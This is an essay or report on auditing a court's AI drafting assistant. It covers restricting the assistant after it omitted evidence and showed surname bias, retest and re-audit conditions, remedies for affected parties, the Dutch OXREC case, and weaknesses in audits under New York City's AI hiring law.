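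Even if the assistant reduces the total number of wrong decisions, that doesn't excuse the breach of a duty owed to each party. A claimant who got a worse decision because of her surname gains nothing from better decisions in other people's cases. The court still needs to compare the assistant with judges working alone, who also make mistakes, to judge what parties would lose if it switched the assistant off. If judges working alone also treat foreign surnames worse, the court needs to fix that as well as the assistant.

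### The verdict on the drafting assistant

The court should stop using the assistant to summarise files, draft decisions and propose awards. It can keep the search function, which finds documents and published law for the judge to read herself, if that function passes a separate test. The search function needs its own test because a document reader that skips images would also leave the photograph out of search results. The list of attachments should come from the case system, which doesn't depend on the model.

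Approval with conditions would be a mistake here. The judges' checking is one of the safeguards that failed, so the obvious condition, that they check drafts more carefully, is not enough. Conditions are suitable when another safeguard can contain the fault. For example, if the model version is missing from the record, the software could block a signature until it is added.

Before a retest, the court should require four changes:

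- The provider finds out why summaries omit documents and repairs the cause.
- The software replaces the parties' names with neutral labels before the model reads the file, including in scanned documents.
- When a judge restores a document, the assistant revises every passage that depends on it. At least half of the 100 new correction tests should involve missing evidence, where most of the failures occurred.
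- The judge's screen lists every attachment beside the draft and marks those the summary doesn't mention. Judges then take a new seeded-error test.

The provider shouldn't be able to repeat the tests until it passes by chance. If judges catch 75% of errors on average, they have about a 12% chance of reaching 80% in one test with 120 flawed drafts, but about a one-in-three chance of doing so at least once in three tests. The audit report should list every attempt, and the provider should have to show what it changed before each retest.

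### Who decides, and what triggers a new audit

| Decision | When it fits | Who should take it |
|---|---|---|
| Approve | Every requirement passes | A judges' committee that didn't choose the system |
| Approve with conditions | The fault is minor, and something other than the judge's vigilance can contain it | The same committee, with a deadline for repair |
| Restrict | One task fails, but others pass their own tests | The same committee |
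| Suspend | A serious fault may be affecting live cases | Any duty officer, at once; the committee reviews it within days |
| Withdraw | The provider can't explain the fault, or it survives a repair | The committee |

The verdict above counts as a restriction. The auditor should recommend a decision but not make it, because the decision also depends on backlogs and points of law. Suspending a system should be easier than restarting it. One person can order a halt on suspicion, but the committee should see test results before lifting it.

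Under the draft regulations of the Supreme Court of India, audit findings "shall decide upon the continued deployment" of a system. The regulations set no pass mark, so a committee could treat an average of 87% as good enough. Regulation 16 also creates a presumption in favour of adopting AI. A court that restricts a tool must give written reasons and go no further than the concern requires. Requiring written reasons is a good idea, but the presumption favours the tool when there is doubt about it.

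The Dutch case shows how long a suspension can take. The inspectorate warned the probation service in July 2025 and recommended in its report that the service fix the faults quickly or suspend the tool. The service corrected the swapped formulas that autumn but kept using OXREC until 12 February 2026. The state secretary says in a set of parliamentary questions and answers (Struijs and Van Bruggen, 2026, *Het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering*) that an earlier pause would not have been responsible because staff needed new working arrangements. According to Privacy-Web's *Risicovol algoritmegebruik door reclassering*, staff used OXREC about 44,000 times a year, so they probably used it some 25,000 more times after the warning.

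The fallback was professional judgment with, for example, a check by a second colleague. The service could have prepared this years earlier. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid saw no need to pause three other risk tools, used for sex offenders, because the inspectorate had found no faults in their software. This decision was too lenient, because nobody had validated two of the tools on Dutch offenders, and a correct calculation doesn't show that a tool works for the people it rates.

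Four events should trigger a new audit of the drafting assistant, though not always a full one:

- **A model update.** The auditor repeats the paired-file and correction tests before judges use the new version. If the drafts look different, judges need a new seeded-error test too. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid likewise recommends checking that software is correct after every change.
- **A new type of case.** Results for money claims are weak evidence about evictions, so the auditor runs every test again, with new pass marks.
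- **An incident.** The auditor tests for the fault that caused it. If nobody can find the cause, the court suspends the system.
- **The passing of a year.** Even if the software hasn't changed, judges may have stopped opening attachments.

### Cases already decided

In the parliamentary answers by Struijs and Van Bruggen, the state secretary says that nobody can establish whether OXREC's faults changed the advice given to courts, because nobody can reconstruct the human judgments behind it. That is fair for the advice, but the scores are calculated, so the service could recalculate them if it kept the answers that staff entered. It could then inform the people whose category had changed. Some of them may have been rated too high, since the swapped formulas raised the estimates for people outside prison.

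The invented court can find wrong decisions more easily because it has decision records. Rereading all 12,000 claims from a year at 90 minutes each would take 18,000 hours. Instead, a program can compare the attachments with the summary and the signed decision, and a clerk can discard the unimportant omissions. Based on the earlier figures, that leaves about 180 claims in which the summary omitted an important document and the judge didn't restore it. Rereading those would take 270 hours and should uncover about 60 wrong decisions.

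To find decisions that the surname may have affected, the court can rerun the year's 3,000 claims from people with foreign surnames on the old version of the system, once with the real surname and once with the substitute. At the rate seen in the test, the outcome would change in about 135 of them. A judge should reread those files, although a changed outcome doesn't prove that the original decision was wrong.

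The court should then write to both parties in each affected claim and say exactly what happened, for example that the summary given to the judge did not mention the photograph. India's draft requires courts to record incidents and share the lessons with other courts, but it does not require them to tell the parties whose cases were affected.

Reopening a case can hurt someone who did nothing wrong. The builder may have spent the €1,800, and he was entitled to treat the matter as closed once the appeal deadline had passed. But an appeal deadline is fair only if the losing party could have discovered the problem in time, and the customer could not see the summary. Her time to appeal should therefore start from the court's letter. To protect the builder, the court should reopen a case only if the error reached the signed decision and probably affected the result.

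If the law allows it, the court could pay the difference itself when the sums are small, so that no winning party would have to return money. If each of the 60 wrong decisions cost someone about €300, as in the bathroom claim, the court would pay about €18,000 in total. Such payments wouldn't help a tenant who had lost her home.

### How a party can contest the use of AI

Lawfare's *Challenging the Machine* treats notice as a precondition for contesting a decision, and recommends notices that people can understand and act on.

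Diakopoulos (2026) notes in *Arguing with AI* that a party can challenge either the explanation of a decision or its justification. In the bathroom claim, the customer can argue that the summary omitted her photograph, or that the law doesn't require her to pay in full for an unfinished wall.

For the argument about the photograph, she needs:

- a notice saying that the assistant summarised the evidence and proposed the award
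- the list of documents the model received, and the summary it produced
- the signed decision and, where deliberations are secret, a statement from someone the judiciary appoints on whether the judge restored the photograph
- the audit's figures on how often summaries omit photographs.

If neither the summary nor the judgment mentions the photograph, the reviewing court should look for evidence that the judge considered it. If the judgment discusses the photograph properly, the complaint should fail, even if the summary omitted it.

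Invented authorities are much easier to prove than bias because they appear in the decision itself, as in the ARIHQ case. Nobody can detect a 3.5% effect from one decision, so a claimant should be able to ask for her file to be run repeatedly with a different surname. A tenants' union or law clinic could also compare many cases. Diakopoulos points out that groups have more resources than individuals and can keep up pressure for longer.

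Diakopoulos cites research on dozens of AI disputes, in which operators sometimes denied responsibility, blamed their staff, withheld information or delayed. The reviewer should therefore have access to the record and the power to change the result. India's draft lets a party apply to the court that used the system, but only over harm from a prohibited use, so a customer whose photograph was missing from an approved summary would probably have to rely on an ordinary appeal.

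### When audits give false assurance

A bad audit can be worse than none, because the court can use it to dismiss complaints. New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is the best-documented example. Employers that use certain automated hiring tools must have an independent auditor test those tools every year for race and sex bias, and must publish a summary.

In Wright and colleagues' *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. The researchers couldn't conclude that the others had broken the law requiring audits, because employers largely decide for themselves whether it covers their tools. One test for coverage is whether the tool's output counts for more than any other factor. A court under a similar rule could avoid an audit by saying that its judges give more weight to the case file than to the system's draft.

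*Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) examined 116 of these audits. The main measure is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. If 50 of 100 men and 40 of 100 women advance, the ratio for women is 0.4/0.5, or 0.8. US agencies generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign, though the New York law sets no pass mark.

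Missing data can make this ratio almost meaningless. Suppose another 20 applicants didn't state their sex. If all 20 were women and none advanced, the women's rate would be 40/120 and the ratio 0.67. If all 20 were women and all advanced, the ratio would be 1. Gerchick and colleagues found that 83% of the audits lacked race or sex data for some applicants. Of the ratios they could check, 28% were below 0.8 if the applicants with missing data resembled the others, and 70% might have been in the worst case.

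At least one audit used randomly generated scores in place of real ones. One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when demographic data were missing for most applicants, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

New York City's supervision of its AI hiring law missed many potential problems. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), the city agency reviewed 32 companies' audits and found one problem, while the New York State Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential problems in the same set. Three-quarters of the Comptroller's test calls to the city's complaint line never reached the agency.

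Published methods would prevent some of these failures. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* points out that the New York rules don't specify whether an audit covers only the tool or the whole decision process. An auditor who tested only the drafting assistant's software could give it a good report without testing a single judge. The court should publish the test plan and pass marks before testing starts, and the invented test files once the auditor has finished with them.

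Publishing the raw results would let outsiders redo the calculations. For the drafting assistant, these results should include the outcome of every pair, correction and planted error, including runs that crashed, with the judges' names removed. Gerchick and colleagues also recommend a central archive, a machine-readable format and a ban on overwriting old audits. Publication has to be compulsory. *Null Compliance* calculates that ignoring the New York law costs an employer at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case based on a published audit could cost more. A court has a similar reason to withhold a bad audit if it expects publication to lead to many appeals.

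Liability for auditors is harder to design. Local Law 144 puts its duties on employers and employment agencies, so an auditor who approves random numbers can't be fined under it. If auditors had to compensate people harmed by a careless report, they would have a reason to refuse bad data. They might also charge more, or write reports so cautious that no court could act on them. A sensible compromise would make auditors liable for conclusions their own data can't support, such as a pass based on mostly missing data, but not for faults a competent test could have missed.
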